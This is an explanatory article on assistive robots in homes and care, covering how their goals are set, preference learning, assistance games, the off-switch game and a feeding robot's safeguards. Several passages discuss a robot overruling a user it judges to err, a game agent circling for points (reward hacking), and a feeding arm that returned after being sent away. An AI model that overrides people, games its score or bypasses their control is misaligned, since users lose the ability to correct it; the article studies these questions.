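# Assistive robots in homes and health care, and how their goals are matched to what people want

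## What assistive robots do and where their goals come from

An assistive robot helps a person with daily life or treatment, through physical work or through talk and prompting. The person it directly serves is called the user, or the care recipient in care settings. A caregiver is a relative or paid worker who helps that person and often also instructs the robot. Every assistive robot acts on a goal, which is a result someone has set for it, such as food brought to the user's mouth, a finished exercise, or a clean floor. Whoever chooses the goal and puts it into a form the robot can act on is often not the user, so a robot can do exactly what its makers intended and still not do what the user wanted or needed.

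### Three families of robot

Physically assistive robots help people through physical interaction. *Physically Assistive Robots*, a review by Nanavati, Ranganeni and Cakmak (2024), covers machines that help people eat, dress or move about, and machines that pick things up for them. One example is the iARM, a robotic arm for wheelchair users, which *On Healthcare Robots* (2021) cites when it describes a shift from fixed feeding machines to arms that do many jobs.

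Socially assistive robots help people through social contact, by encouraging, reminding or coaching them, or by keeping them company. Hector, a mobile robot, assisted older adults with cognitive impairments in a smart home. Stegner and Mutlu (2022) recount in *Designing for Caregiving* that the older adults found Hector useful and enjoyable, while their relatives wanted to set it up and control it themselves.

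Home service robots do chores and errands for residents. Care-O-bot 3 is a prototype "butler" with an arm and a tray. The German research institute Fraunhofer IPA developed it to help people stay in their own homes, then tried it in a care home, as the institute's *Service robots in nursing homes* reported in July 2011. Families of assistive robots overlap, and in that trial Care-O-bot 3 served drinks but also ran memory games and recited poems.

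Much of this work concerns activities of daily living, the basic self-care tasks a person must manage to live without help. StatPearls' *Activities of Daily Living* (2025), a reference text for clinicians, lists six: moving about, eating, dressing, personal hygiene, continence and using the toilet. Shopping, cooking, housework, handling money and managing medicines form a separate group, the instrumental activities, which take more planning. People usually need help with these first.

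Research on assistive robots does not follow need very closely. The 87 papers that Nanavati and colleagues reviewed cluster around navigation, feeding and housework. Comparatively few cover dressing, bathing or medicines, which many people need help with. According to *On Healthcare Robots*, older adults prefer robot help with chores and with finding and fetching things. In *Evaluating Customization of Remote Tele-operation Interfaces for Assistive Robots* (2023), all the participants with motor impairments said they would have a robot retrieve items around the house, and two mentioned water specifically.

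### Four ways to give a robot a goal

Even a simple description of a task, such as "bring someone a glass of water", leaves out details, and how much it leaves out depends on how the robot is given its goal.

Some assistive robots follow a fixed program. Care-O-bot 3 filled cups at a dispenser and carried them round on its tray. It logged each drink in a database of residents and used the log to identify people who had drunk too little. Caregivers gave it the day's instructions on a screen. Birgit Graf, the engineer who led the work, says the task was chosen because regular drinks prevent dehydration and offering them takes up a great deal of staff time (Graf, in *Service robots at residential care facilities*). These are good reasons, but they are the institution's. A rule that picks out whoever has drunk least doesn't account for a resident who would rather have tea, or one who cannot safely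 swallow thin liquids. For this reason, a caregiver in Stegner and Mutlu's study wanted a member of staff to double-check the robot at mealtimes against diets such as thickened liquids.

**Settings the user adjusts.** The drinks robot described in Fraunhofer IPA's *Robotic service assistant serves drinks to residents* carried up to 28 drinks or snacks and let residents choose on a touch screen. More often, settings control how a robot behaves. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), a study for users with paralysis, covers how fast the robot moves, how often it notifies the user, and how far away it stops. Users can adjust only the settings a designer has supplied, and they have to know in advance how they want them set. Caregivers told Stegner and Mutlu that nobody writes down which blankets a resident likes or in what order, and that some residents discover their own routine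 only once a caregiver starts working with them.

**A reward function.** This is a rule that scores outcomes with a number, which the robot tries to make as large as possible. Suppose a programmer writes the following by hand for the water errand:

score = 10 × (glass delivered) − 0.1 × (seconds taken) − 5 × (water spilled)

"Delivered" and "spilled" each count as 1 if they happen and 0 if they don't. The planner, the part of the software that chooses the robot's next action, compares two routes. One takes 30 seconds and passes close to the user's sleeping husband, for a score of 7. The other goes through the hall, takes 50 seconds and scores 5. The robot takes the first route because the formula does not include the husband's sleep. The programmer can add a term for it, but must then decide how many seconds of delay his sleep is worth, and anything else missing from the formula still has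 no effect on the score. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) describes a real case in which a program trained to maximise its score in the computer game CoastRunners went round in circles and never finished the race.

A robot can also estimate the reward function from a person's choices, corrections, words or habits, which is called preference learning. However, Gabriel notes that many different reward functions fit the same behaviour. A woman who always drinks from the blue cup may like blue, or that cup may be the lightest. Some designs therefore keep the robot uncertain about which explanation is right.

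An instruction in ordinary language, such as "Could you get me some water?", is the easiest kind of goal to give and probably the least complete. *PARAssist* (Aliasghari and Nejat, 2026) sorts the gaps in spoken requests into three types: which object the person means, where things should go, and what kind of help they want. Robots handle these gaps by inferring the answer, asking the person, or suggesting tasks to choose from.

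PARAssist bases its suggestions on the user's history. A vision-language model, an AI model that takes images and text and answers in text, estimates how physically and mentally demanding various tasks are. The system labels tasks 0 if the user does them alone and 1 if the user hands them to the robot, and from these it learns what sort of task this person tends to hand over. When the user makes a vague request, the system multiplies each candidate task's relevance to the situation by a preference score, the estimated chance that the user would want help with it. In an invented example, pouring from the jug beside the chair has a relevance of 0.8 but a preference score of only 0.3, because the user normally pours for herself, so the product is 0.24. Fetching a glass from the kitchen has a relevance of 0.6 and a preference score of 0.9, which gives 0.54, so the robot offers to do that first.

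The method assumes that someone who does a task herself didn't want help, which is not always a safe assumption. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025) quotes a care-home resident who did not want to "burden" the robot too much. If she keeps fetching her own water out of politeness, the system will learn that she prefers to fetch it herself.

### Orders, preferences, welfare and other people

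These gaps raise the question of what the robot should aim for. Gabriel distinguishes six possible targets for an AI system: instructions, intentions, the preferences a person's behaviour reveals, the preferences a person would have if rational and informed, well-being, and moral values. For assistive robots, four broader categories are usually enough: what a person orders, what they prefer, what is good for them, and what other people affected want. Any two of these can differ, even in a task as simple as bringing someone a glass of water.

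| What comes apart | Example |
|---|---|
| Order and preference | She asks for water because she thinks the robot can't make tea, which she would rather have. |
| Order and welfare | He orders plain water, but he can safely swallow only thickened liquids. |
| Order and others' wishes | She sends the robot for water at 3 a.m.; her husband wants it to stay still so that he can sleep. |
| Preference and welfare | He would rather drink nothing after lunch, to save trips to the toilet, and he is dehydrated. |
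| Preference and others' wishes | She likes the robot to announce every step aloud; her roommate wants quiet. |
| Welfare and others' wishes | He does best drinking slowly; the staff want the drinks round over by three. |

Gabriel's case against relying on any single target also applies well to care. A machine that follows orders to the letter can hurt the person giving them, as King Midas was hurt by getting what he asked for. Preferences can rest on bad information or be harmful to the person who holds them. They also adapt to circumstances, so someone who has spent years waiting for help may have come to want little. Even well-being, which seems a safer target, covers more than health, since the usual accounts of it include autonomy and social relationships. Pressing water on someone who has refused it may improve their hydration and still leave them worse off.

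Gabriel concentrates on one person with one machine. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) asks whether developers should consider only the user, or also the preferences, goals and well-being of others. This question comes up every day in a care home. *Considerations for End-User Development in the Caregiving Domain* (2024) describes a hypothetical robot that refills the residents' water each afternoon. A caregiver interrupts it to have it urgently tell a resident that her shower will be late because of an emergency, so the others wait longer for their water. The resident asks who has had an accident, but the robot must not tell her, to protect that person's privacy.

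The people interviewed for *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* agreed that a resident's autonomy should come before care when the two conflict. One relative said the robot "should motivate but not decide". They agreed less when safety was involved, and caregivers thought that some residents should not be free to walk back to their rooms alone. Stegner and Mutlu found that all but one of the caregivers who discussed giving the robot commands wanted it to follow a hierarchy of authority. One caregiver suggested that a nurse manager should set the robot's priorities. Their study covered seven caregivers at one facility in the American Midwest, and residents might prefer a different hierarchy.

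### A taxonomy of preferences

Robot engineers have studied preferences the most systematically of the four, partly because people often agree on the result of a physical task. *Improving through Interaction* (2026) points out that people who agree on the result still differ over how the robot should achieve it. Canal, Alenyà and Torras (2017), in *A Taxonomy of Preferences for Physically Assistive Robots*, set out to classify those differences so that a planner could use them.

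Canal and colleagues classify preferences in two main ways. A preference is global if it applies to most tasks and specific if it applies to one. It is primary if the robot can act on it directly, and a modifier if it states the condition under which a primary preference holds, such as the time of day, the room or who else is present. They also separate preferences that help the robot choose between actions, such as whether to speak before putting a shoe on someone's foot, from those that adjust an action already chosen, such as how hard to push.

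They illustrate all this with an invented user, Aunt Mery, who is 80, lives alone, and has lower back pain and a healing fracture in her right arm. Globally, she wants the robot to move at medium speed, to talk to her, and to make jokes, but to be polite when she has company. Her specific preferences include these:

- **Feeding:** slow movement in the morning, because she likes a calm breakfast. The spoon should stop outside her mouth. The robot should approach from her left in the kitchen and from her right in the dining room.
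- **Shoe fitting:** left foot first. She can hold the foot up for 30 seconds when alone, and for a minute when a relative is there to help.
- **Dressing:** right arm first, since it is the injured one, with low force on that sleeve. If a caregiver is present, both arms together.

When preferences conflict, the robot follows a fixed order of precedence. A specific preference overrides a global one, and a preference whose modifier currently applies overrides one without a modifier. So the robot feeds Mery slowly at breakfast and goes back to medium speed at other meals.

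Canal and colleagues require the robot to be safe from the start, and no user setting can change that. But they treat physical limits as preferences, so a person who cannot move her right arm "prefers" not to use it. This keeps the scheme simple but blurs the difference between a wish and a need. The scheme puts jokes, which Mery can do without, in the same category as low force on a broken arm, which she needs. It includes other people only as company that changes what Mery wants, and does not represent what the caregiver wants.

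### Does following preferences improve the help?

Four years later, in *Are Preferences Useful for Better Assistance?*, the same team (Canal, Torras and Alenyà, 2021) tested the idea with 30 healthy, able-bodied volunteers aged 20 to 39. Robot arms simulated feeding them with an empty spoon, fitted a shoe and put a sleeved garment on them. Before each task, the volunteers chose how fast the robot should move and how much it should talk. For feeding, they also chose how close the spoon should come. For the shoe and the garment, they specified how far they could move their right foot or arm, and they were allowed to act out an injury.

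The robot used a hand-written reward function that rewarded actions fitting the chosen preferences and penalized others. The planner could therefore still go against a preference if doing so gave a higher total reward. The programmers also added their own judgments. For instance, when moving fast, the robot tried not to approach from the front, because they thought that was more threatening.

Each volunteer did all three tasks twice. The robot followed the volunteer's choices only on the first run of one task, only on the second run of another, and on neither run of the remaining task. The volunteers did not know which was which, and afterwards they said which run, if either, had used their preferences. They were right in 67% of cases for feeding, 80% for the shoe and 70% for the garment, or 72% overall. Random answers would have been right about a third of the time. Volunteers made the most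 mistakes on the task where neither run had followed their choices, because some of them picked a run anyway.

The volunteers also rated, from 1 to 5, how much they agreed that the interaction was more pleasant when the robot used their preferences. The average was 4.02 for tasks in which one of the two runs used their preferences and 3.27 for tasks in which neither did. The difference was statistically significant for the shoe, for the garment and for all tasks together, but Canal and colleagues report no such result for feeding.

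This is decent evidence that people notice when a robot does as they asked, but weaker evidence that doing so improves the help. The statement about pleasantness assumes that the robot used the preferences at some point, so people who saw no difference had no sensible way to answer it. In the comparison run, the robot followed preferences deliberately different from the ones the volunteer had picked, rather than neutral default settings. The study therefore shows that people like having their wishes followed more than having them contradicted, but not how much personal settings add to a sensible default.

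Canal and colleagues tested their robot without disabled participants because they thought the technology too immature for people who depend on care, and they call for a follow-up with disabled users. Half of the papers that Nanavati and colleagues reviewed also involved no disabled participants, and the reviewers warn against generalising from people without disabilities. A volunteer who dislikes the way the spoon approaches can lean back or take hold of it, but many of the people who need a feeding robot can do neither. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* studies users with paralysis, but it leaves out feeding and complex handovers, and a human operator controlled the robot's arm.

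## The assistance game, a model of a robot unsure what a person wants

Canal and colleagues' volunteers told the robot their preferences before it moved. In a home, a robot usually has to start with less information. An assistance game is a mathematical model of this situation, in which a person and a robot share one reward function, or way of scoring outcomes, that only the person knows. The robot tries to maximise the score, so it has to work out from the person's behaviour what would raise it.

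In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) set out the version of the assistance game that much later work builds on. They started from inverse reinforcement learning, which estimates a person's reward function by watching them act, and saw two problems with using it for assistance. First, a robot that copies the reward function of a man who wants coffee every morning will try to get coffee for itself instead of for him. Second, the technique assumes that he acts as efficiently as he would alone, but he might teach the robot more by slowing down and showing it where he keeps the spare coffee.

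### The parts of the game

For a robot that fetches things for a user, the game has these parts:

- a set of states, s, each describing the situation at one moment, such as where the user, the robot, the glass and the pill box are
- a set of actions for the person (speaking, pointing, reaching) and another for the robot (fetching, asking, waiting)
- a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state, given the current one and both players' actions
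- a parameter, θ, which stands for what the person wants; only she observes it, and it stays fixed throughout the game
- a reward function, R(s, aH, aR; θ), which gives both players the same score for the state and their two actions
- a starting probability for each combination of first state and θ, which both players know
- a discount factor between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

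At each step, the person and the robot both see the state, choose their actions, receive the same reward and observe each other's actions. The solution is a pair of strategies, one for each player, that together earn the highest expected total reward. Designers don't have to add a separate reward for learning or teaching, because both raise the shared reward.

The robot holds a belief, meaning a probability for each possible value of θ, and updates it by Bayes' rule after each thing the person does. Suppose it starts out 70% sure that the user wants water and 30% sure that she wants her pills. She glances at the pill box. If people who want pills glance at it 80% of the time, and people who want water 20% of the time, the new probability of water is (0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8), or about 0.37. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that there is a best pair of strategies for the person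 and the robot that depends only on the current state and this belief, so the robot can discard the rest of the history.

### When to ask and when to watch

Now suppose the robot can ask before it fetches anything. The right item is worth +10 and the wrong one −10. A question costs c, which covers the user's time and effort, and she always answers correctly. If p is the probability that she wants water, and water is the likelier of the two, the options are worth:

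fetching water at once = 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

asking first = 10 − c

Asking is better when p is below 1 − c/20. At p = 0.7, fetching the water is worth 4. If c = 2, asking is worth 8, so the robot should ask. If c = 7, asking is worth only 3, so the robot should fetch the water without asking. A value of 7 might be right for a user who finds answering exhausting, though designers would have to measure that burden. The robot will then bring her the wrong thing three times in ten. Under this rule, the people who find it hardest to complain about mistaken deliveries also receive the most of them.

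Whether the robot should ask depends on how bad a mistake would be as well as how likely it is. If leaving her without pills she needed had a value of −50 instead of −10, fetching water at p = 0.7 would be worth 7 − 15 = −8, and the robot should ask even at c = 7.

The only drawback of watching is that the user waits longer. Suppose c is back at 7, a mistake is worth −10, and the robot waits to see whether she glances at the pill box. There is a 62% chance that she won't. If she doesn't, the probability that she wants water rises to 0.90, and fetching it is worth about 8.1. If she does, the probability drops to 0.37, and asking, which is worth 3, is better than fetching either item. On average, waiting is worth about 6.1, compared with 4 for fetching at once, so waiting is better unless the delay reduces its value by more than about 2. When c is small, watching adds almost nothing, because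 asking already reveals what she wants.

The person, too, has reason to behave differently when a robot is learning from her. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, she makes two items, each a staple or a paperclip, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If she values a staple at 0.51 and a paperclip at 0.49, she would make two staples when working alone, worth 1.02. But the robot would then make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a navigation task with 500 randomly chosen reward functions, and the robot estimated the rewards better from demonstrations designed to teach than from efficient ones.

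A robot that doesn't expect a person to teach it through her moves can become impossible to correct. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) show this in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* with a person and a robot who take turns building either an L or another shape from blocks. Once two blocks are stacked, someone who wants the L can sensibly put the next block on top or at the side, while someone who wants the other shape has to put it at the side. A robot that assumes she is merely building treats a block at the side as weak evidence for the other shape, since it fits both. If the robot began more than two-thirds sure that she wanted the L, it will finish the L whatever she does on her turn. A robot that assumes she chooses her moves to inform it will infer from a block at the side that she wants the other shape, because she would have put the block on top if she wanted the L.

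This matters for users who can make only a few signals, because one signal then has to stand for several wishes. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's remedy is exact only for games in which a single move can settle the question, and they tested it only on the blocks.

Larger games are hard to solve because the robot has to plan over every belief it might form. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduces the computation by an exponential factor and drops the requirement that the person be rational. For games that repeat many times, *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives efficient algorithms that eventually earn at least about 63% of what the best pair of strategies could. It also proves that guaranteeing a better fraction is computationally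 intractable.

Approximate methods can still produce a useful helper. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant to help people build houses in a version of the computer game Minecraft. The assistant was not told which of more than 10^400 possible houses the player had in mind. When a player broke one block of a wall that the assistant had built too high, it removed the other extra blocks itself. Players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. However, a mistake with food or medicine may be impossible to undo, whereas a misplaced block takes one action to remove.

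### Leaving the decision to the person

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, gives a robot three options. It can act at once without asking the person, propose the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off, or switch itself off, which is worth 0.

Suppose that helping a user out of bed is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise, because she may be dizzy. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2. Deferring to a user who never makes mistakes is worth 6, because she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad. The difference of 4 is the expected harm she prevents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot never loses by deferring to a rational person, and strictly gains if it thinks the action could turn out good or bad. A robot that is certain of its goal gains nothing by deferring, and loses if the person might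 make mistakes. The result concerns whether a robot has an incentive to bypass the person's control, but a physical stop button has to work whatever the software has calculated.

If the user judges wrongly with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth 6(1 − e) − 4e = 6 − 10e, which is more than acting is worth only when e is below 0.4. In general, the robot should defer as long as the user is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. If it were 90% sure that getting up was good for her, it would overrule her if she erred more than one time in ten. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) reduces the game to a similar pair of probabilities, one that the person prefers the action and one that she decides rationally.

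In the game, the robot's best move can therefore be to take the decision away from a user with impaired judgement. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this for a toddler riding alone in a self-driving car, who should not have an off switch. They add that the argument clearly does not apply to an adult with a physical disability, but a robot could easily confuse the two. A tremor that makes someone press the wrong button raises e without affecting her judgement, so she needs a better button. Confusion also comes and goes, and a woman who has lost track of the date may still know that she feels dizzy. If the robot bases a single error rate on her diagnosis, it will overrule her on matters she understands.

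Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also model human error with a formula that makes mistakes rarer as more is at stake. A person confused by illness, however, may get a trivial choice right and a dangerous one wrong.

The game also gives no weight to being overruled, so getting out of bed scores the same whether she agreed to it or the robot went ahead without her agreement. If acting without permission carried a penalty of 2, acting at once would be worth 0, and deferring would be better until e reached 0.6. Above 0.6, acting at once and doing nothing would be equally good, and with any larger penalty the robot should do nothing. The size of the penalty can't be derived from the game, but including one would bring the game closer to the view of the people interviewed for *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, who put a resident's autonomy before care.

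Always deferring to a user may not be best even if she never makes mistakes, because she and the robot may each know something the other doesn't. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) imagine a person who wants an assistant to delete some files. Only she knows which operating system she has, and only the assistant knows which one its code suits. Always asking her earns an average payoff of 1, while the best plan earns 1.75. Under that plan, the assistant runs the older type of code without asking, because its failures do little harm, but asks before running the newer type, which can crash the computer. A care robot that has the day's medicine log is in much the same position with a user who knows how she feels. Garber and colleagues also found cases in which giving the person more information makes the best assistant defer less. Their analysis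 assumes that asking her places no burden on her, which isn't true for the exhausted user.

### Task reward and preference reward

In the assistance game, the robot works for the person's full reward from the start, although it cannot see it. Qin, Ban and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Human-Aware Robot Policies for Adaptive Assistance*, argue that real robots usually begin with only part of it. They divide the person's reward in two:

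person's reward = task reward + preference reward

The task reward depends on, for example, whether the food reached the mouth. The preference reward subtracts points for spilling food, touching the body in the wrong place and pressing too hard (typically with more than 10 newtons, about the weight of a one-kilogram bag). Users differ in how much each penalty counts, and the robot does not know these preferences.

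Qin and colleagues added two components to a standard learning program. One predicts how the person is about to move. The other estimates her weights from her behavior, without asking her questions, and adds the estimated preference reward to the robot's own score.

They tested the system on simulated users. In feeding, across four sets of weights, the standard program succeeded in 98.8% of trials and earned an average human reward of 109. The full system succeeded every time and scored 119, slightly more than the 116 that the standard program reached when trained on the person's full reward. In giving drinks, the full system raised the success rate from 90% to 100% and cut the spill penalty from 53 to 16.5. In bed bathing, it raised the success rate from 15% to 60%.

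Predicting movement accounted for most of the improvement in the feeding score, raising it from 109.1 to 118.2. Estimating the weights added only another half point, but it cut the spill penalty from 2.9 to 0.7 and the penalty for excessive force from 4.6 to 0.3. The paper gives two figures for the standard program's force penalty, 4.6 and 18.6, so it is unclear how much gentler the full system is.

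These experiments cover a narrow range of preferences. The simulated users all dislike spilled food and hard jabs, differing only in how much, and none wants to hold the spoon herself. The simulated user and the robot also learned together, over about 12 hours of computing for the feeding task, far more practice than a real person could sit through. Training weighted the estimated preferences in proportion to the robot's recent success rate, so a robot that still missed the mouth received little penalty for being rough. A real user would have to be protected from this roughness, which is harmless in simulation.

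### Does adopting a person's values help?

Qin and colleagues assume that a robot should adopt a person's reward function once it has learned it. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption at the University of Michigan in *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, though their task was a military game unrelated to care. The 54 participants, all students, took a soldier through 40 sites where gunmen might be hiding. At each site, a program advised whether to use an armoured robot for protection. Using it kept the soldier safe but took about 15 seconds, and players differed in how they weighed the soldier's health against time.

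Every student played with three versions of the program. One assumed the player's weights matched its own. Another learned the player's weights to predict what they would do, but still acted on its own. The last learned the player's weights and adopted them. For 30 students, the learning began from a good estimate based on earlier players, and for the other 24 it began from no information. The table compares the version that never learned with the one that adopted the player's weights.

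| | Good estimate, never learned | Good estimate, adopted weights | No information, never learned | No information, adopted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| Advice followed (out of 40) | 36.0 | 36.0 | 28.2 | 35.6 |
| Team performance | 61.5 | 55.8 | 45.9 | 51.6 |

Adopting the player's weights raised trust only when the program started without a good estimate. In that case, players also felt less frustrated and thought they had done better. But Bhat and colleagues, who scored performance by each player's stated priorities, found no statistically significant differences in either group. When the program started with a good estimate, players were less willing to rely on the version that adapted than on the one that never learned, perhaps because the adapting version was harder to predict.

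In this experiment, personal settings added nothing measurable to a sensible default, a question Canal and colleagues' study had left open. Players trusted a robot with a fixed default drawn from similar players slightly more than one that learned about each player from scratch, though the comparison is rough because the two groups were different people. The participants were also students at one university, who are fairly alike, while people who need care vary much more in what they can do and what they want. It is also unclear whether care robots should aim for more trust without better results, since this may just mean that users follow more of a robot's advice.

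Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024) simulated the same kind of mission in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* and found that mismatched values reduced trust mainly when threats were common. Trust could also stay low when the person and the program were both extremely cautious, because most precautions turned out to be unnecessary and the simulated people judged the advice by what happened. For the same reason, even a user who is afraid of falling could come to distrust a robot that always tells them to use a walking frame.

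### What the game takes for granted

The assistance game has only one human. A user's husband, daughter and paid caregiver may all want different things from the same robot, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave the case of people with competing objectives to future work. One option, which is mathematically valid, is to make the shared reward a weighted sum of what each person wants. But someone has to choose the weights, and the dispute is mostly about how much each person's wishes should count. Each person would also gain by exaggerating what they want, so the robot could no longer rely on them to teach it honestly.

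The assistance game also assumes that what the person wants, θ, never changes. θ can still include rules such as "tea in the morning, water after pills", if the state includes the time of day and whether she has taken her pills. But the model does not cover a real change of mind. If she has taken water every morning for months and then decides she prefers tea, the robot will be almost certain that she wants water and will treat her reach for the teapot as a slip. Designers can make the robot give less weight to old evidence, but it will then ask more questions about preferences that have not changed.

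The assumption that the robot knows how people make mistakes is harder to justify. If a user pushes a cup away, she may not want it, or her arm may have jerked. The movement is the same, so the robot's conclusion depends on the error rate someone gave it. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' navigation task, the robot learned best when it expected the person to be somewhat unreliable, and worse when it expected the person to act perfectly or at random. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes a game in which the robot knows neither the person's tastes nor how error-prone she is, but both players still know the probability distributions her tastes and errors are drawn from.

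One practical answer, used in the Minecraft work, is to learn people's errors from recordings. Laidlaw and colleagues found that models of people as near-perfect score maximisers predicted real players badly. A model that combined planning with imitation of five people over 18 recorded sessions did better, and the assistant they trained on it helped real players. Recordings of five able players may be enough to model others like them, but we can learn little from them about the errors of someone with a tremor or advancing dementia, which differ from other people's and may change from month to month.

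### Goals misstated through wrong beliefs about the robot

The game also assumes that the person understands what the robot can do. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Goal Alignment*, argue that much of what people tell robots is based on mistaken beliefs about what the robots can do. In their example, a user asks for a cup of tea and explains that the robot should fetch the ladder, climb up to the good tea leaves, and brew them. She doesn't know that the robot can't climb ladders. If it tries to follow her plan, it will fail, and if it ignores the plan and just makes tea, it will use the poor leaves at the bottom of the cupboard.

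In their method, the robot simulates the plan she expected it to follow, based on what she believes it can do, and lists everything that would be true at the end: the tea is made, it contains good leaves, the ladder stands by the cupboard, and the robot has used the ladder. Her real goal is somewhere in that list. If the robot can bring about the whole list in some other way, it does so without asking. If it can't, it asks about single items, such as whether she minds if it doesn't use the ladder, starting with the questions whose answers it expects to help most. It does not ask whether tea is all she wants, because people leave out things they take for granted, such as that tea should contain water.

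The tea example took 4.2 questions on average. If each question subtracted 2 points, those questions would use up most of the 10 points that the right item was worth in the earlier errand. The method needed no questions on 13 of 25 standard planning problems, but on the worst problem it averaged 29 out of a possible 55. The tests involved no people. Mechergui and Sreedharan created the mistaken beliefs by deleting parts of the robot's model at random, and they assume that the robot already knows exactly what the user believes about it.

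In a follow-up, *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) proved that in some cases no reward function can both look right to the person writing it and make the robot do what she wants. For example, a supervisor wants a robot to press whichever of two switches leads to a safe result, but she is mistaken about which switch that is. Every reward function that looks right to her therefore sends the robot to the unsafe result. They conclude that a robot should aim for the outcome she expects rather than treat the reward function she wrote as the true one.

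This is a stronger objection to robots that take a stated reward at face value than to the assistance game, where θ can record that she wants the safe result. The difficulty for the game is inferring θ from her behaviour, which also depends on what she believes about the robot. A defender of the game can treat those beliefs as a second unknown, but the two are hard to tell apart. A woman who asks for water may want water, or she may want tea and think the robot can't make it. The robot can't find out which by watching her, however long it waits, but it might by telling her that it can also make tea.

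## Feeding robots and how much control the eater keeps

In an assistance game, a robot learns what a person wants by watching her. Feeding robots mostly let her choose the food herself, and often she also tells the robot when to bring it. She or the robot must still make other decisions, such as how to spear the food, how fast to move and when to approach. Making them herself takes effort, which can be considerable if she works a phone with her mouth, but the robot may make choices she doesn't want.

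Users of the Morewood Spoon Lifter, from the 1970s, pushed food into a spoon with a rod worn on the head and worked the spoon with a pedal. Companies later sold several feeding robots but withdrew most of them, perhaps because their fixed movements dropped food and strained users' necks. Newer research robots use cameras and force sensors to find the food and the mouth. *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (2019) describes tests of one such robot with nine able-bodied people and eight people who had difficulty feeding themselves. Henry Evans, who has quadriplegia (paralysis of all four limbs), also used it to feed himself at home.

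### One bite with the Washington robot

*Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System* (2025), by Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues, describes a robot from the University of Washington that has fed people whole meals outside the laboratory. The team designed it with Tyler Schrenk and Jonathan Ko, who both had quadriplegia from spinal cord injuries. For a long time Schrenk would let only his mother feed him, and otherwise did not eat. With a robot, he said, "it would be me feeding me". He died in 2023, months before a planned trial in his home, and his friend Ko carried on the work.

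The robot is an arm with a camera on its wrist and a force sensor on its fork. It attaches to a wheelchair or a hospital table. Users control it through a web app on their own phone or tablet, with whatever they normally use to work the device, such as a stylus, voice control or a mouth joystick. Someone else has to set up the robot and cut the food. A bite then goes like this:

1. The arm moves above the plate and sends a live picture to the app. The user taps a point on the piece of food they want.
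2. An image model draws three possible outlines of that piece, each with a dot where the fork would go in. The user picks one or taps again.
3. The fork goes into the food and lifts it.
4. The arm moves to a "resting" position and waits. The user asks for the bite or, if the fork missed, sends the arm back to the plate.
5. The arm moves in front of the user and the camera finds the face. The fork travels in a straight line towards the mouth and stops at a distance the user can set.
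6. The user takes the bite and sends the arm away.

The team also considered buttons labelled with the names of foods. Pressing a button takes less effort than tapping a point in a picture, but the user can't do much if the robot keeps mistaking the tofu for chicken. Tapping the picture works even when the software can't name the food.

Users who find all these steps tiring can let the robot continue by itself at three points. After picking up food, for example, the software estimates the probability that something is on the fork. If the estimate stays at about 0.75 or higher for three seconds, the arm moves to the user's face. If it stays at about 0.25 or lower, the arm returns to the plate. Otherwise, the arm waits for the user.

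In an early version of this feature, if a user sent the arm away from their mouth while automatic approach was on, the camera detected their face again and the fork came straight back. The software treated a face in the right place as a sign that the user wanted to eat, even though the user had just indicated the opposite. Nanavati and colleagues fixed this bug after the first participant's meal.

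### Safeguards and levels of control

The robot abandons a movement when the force on the fork exceeds a limit. The limit is 1 newton near the face (roughly the weight of a 100-gram object), about 50 newtons for pushing into food, and 4 newtons for other movements. The user also has a stop button within reach. A watchdog program checks 60 times a second that the button and the force sensor are connected and that nobody has pressed the button. The arm stops if it goes half a second without an all-clear signal from the watchdog. For most participants in the first study, the fork's speed limit near the mouth was 12 centimetres a second, so it could travel up to 6 centimetres in that time, which is why the force limit matters even when the watchdog works as intended.

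Users can choose between three levels of control, a design known as variable autonomy. While the arm moves by itself, the user supervises and can pause it. Once it has paused, the app offers options such as continuing, trying again or going back. The user can also take over completely and steer the fork or individual joints with buttons, which is teleoperation by the person eating rather than by a company's remote staff.

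### Six meals outside the laboratory

In the first study, Ko and five other people with motor impairments each ate a meal of their choice in a university cafeteria, office or conference room. They could not steer the arm directly and could change very few settings. In the table, workload is a score from 0 to 100 on a standard questionnaire, where 37 is typical. A usability grade of C is average.

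| User and control method | Median time per bite | Bites picked up | Times researchers stepped in | Workload | Usability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1, voice | 2:26 | 79% | 1 | 18 | D |
| P2, stylus | 1:10 | 65% | 10 | 29 | C |
| P3, stylus | 1:00 | 69% | 7 | 38 | F |
| P4, touch | 1:10 | 88% | 3 | 20 | A+ |
| P5, touch | 1:15 | 79% | 1 | 19 | B+ |
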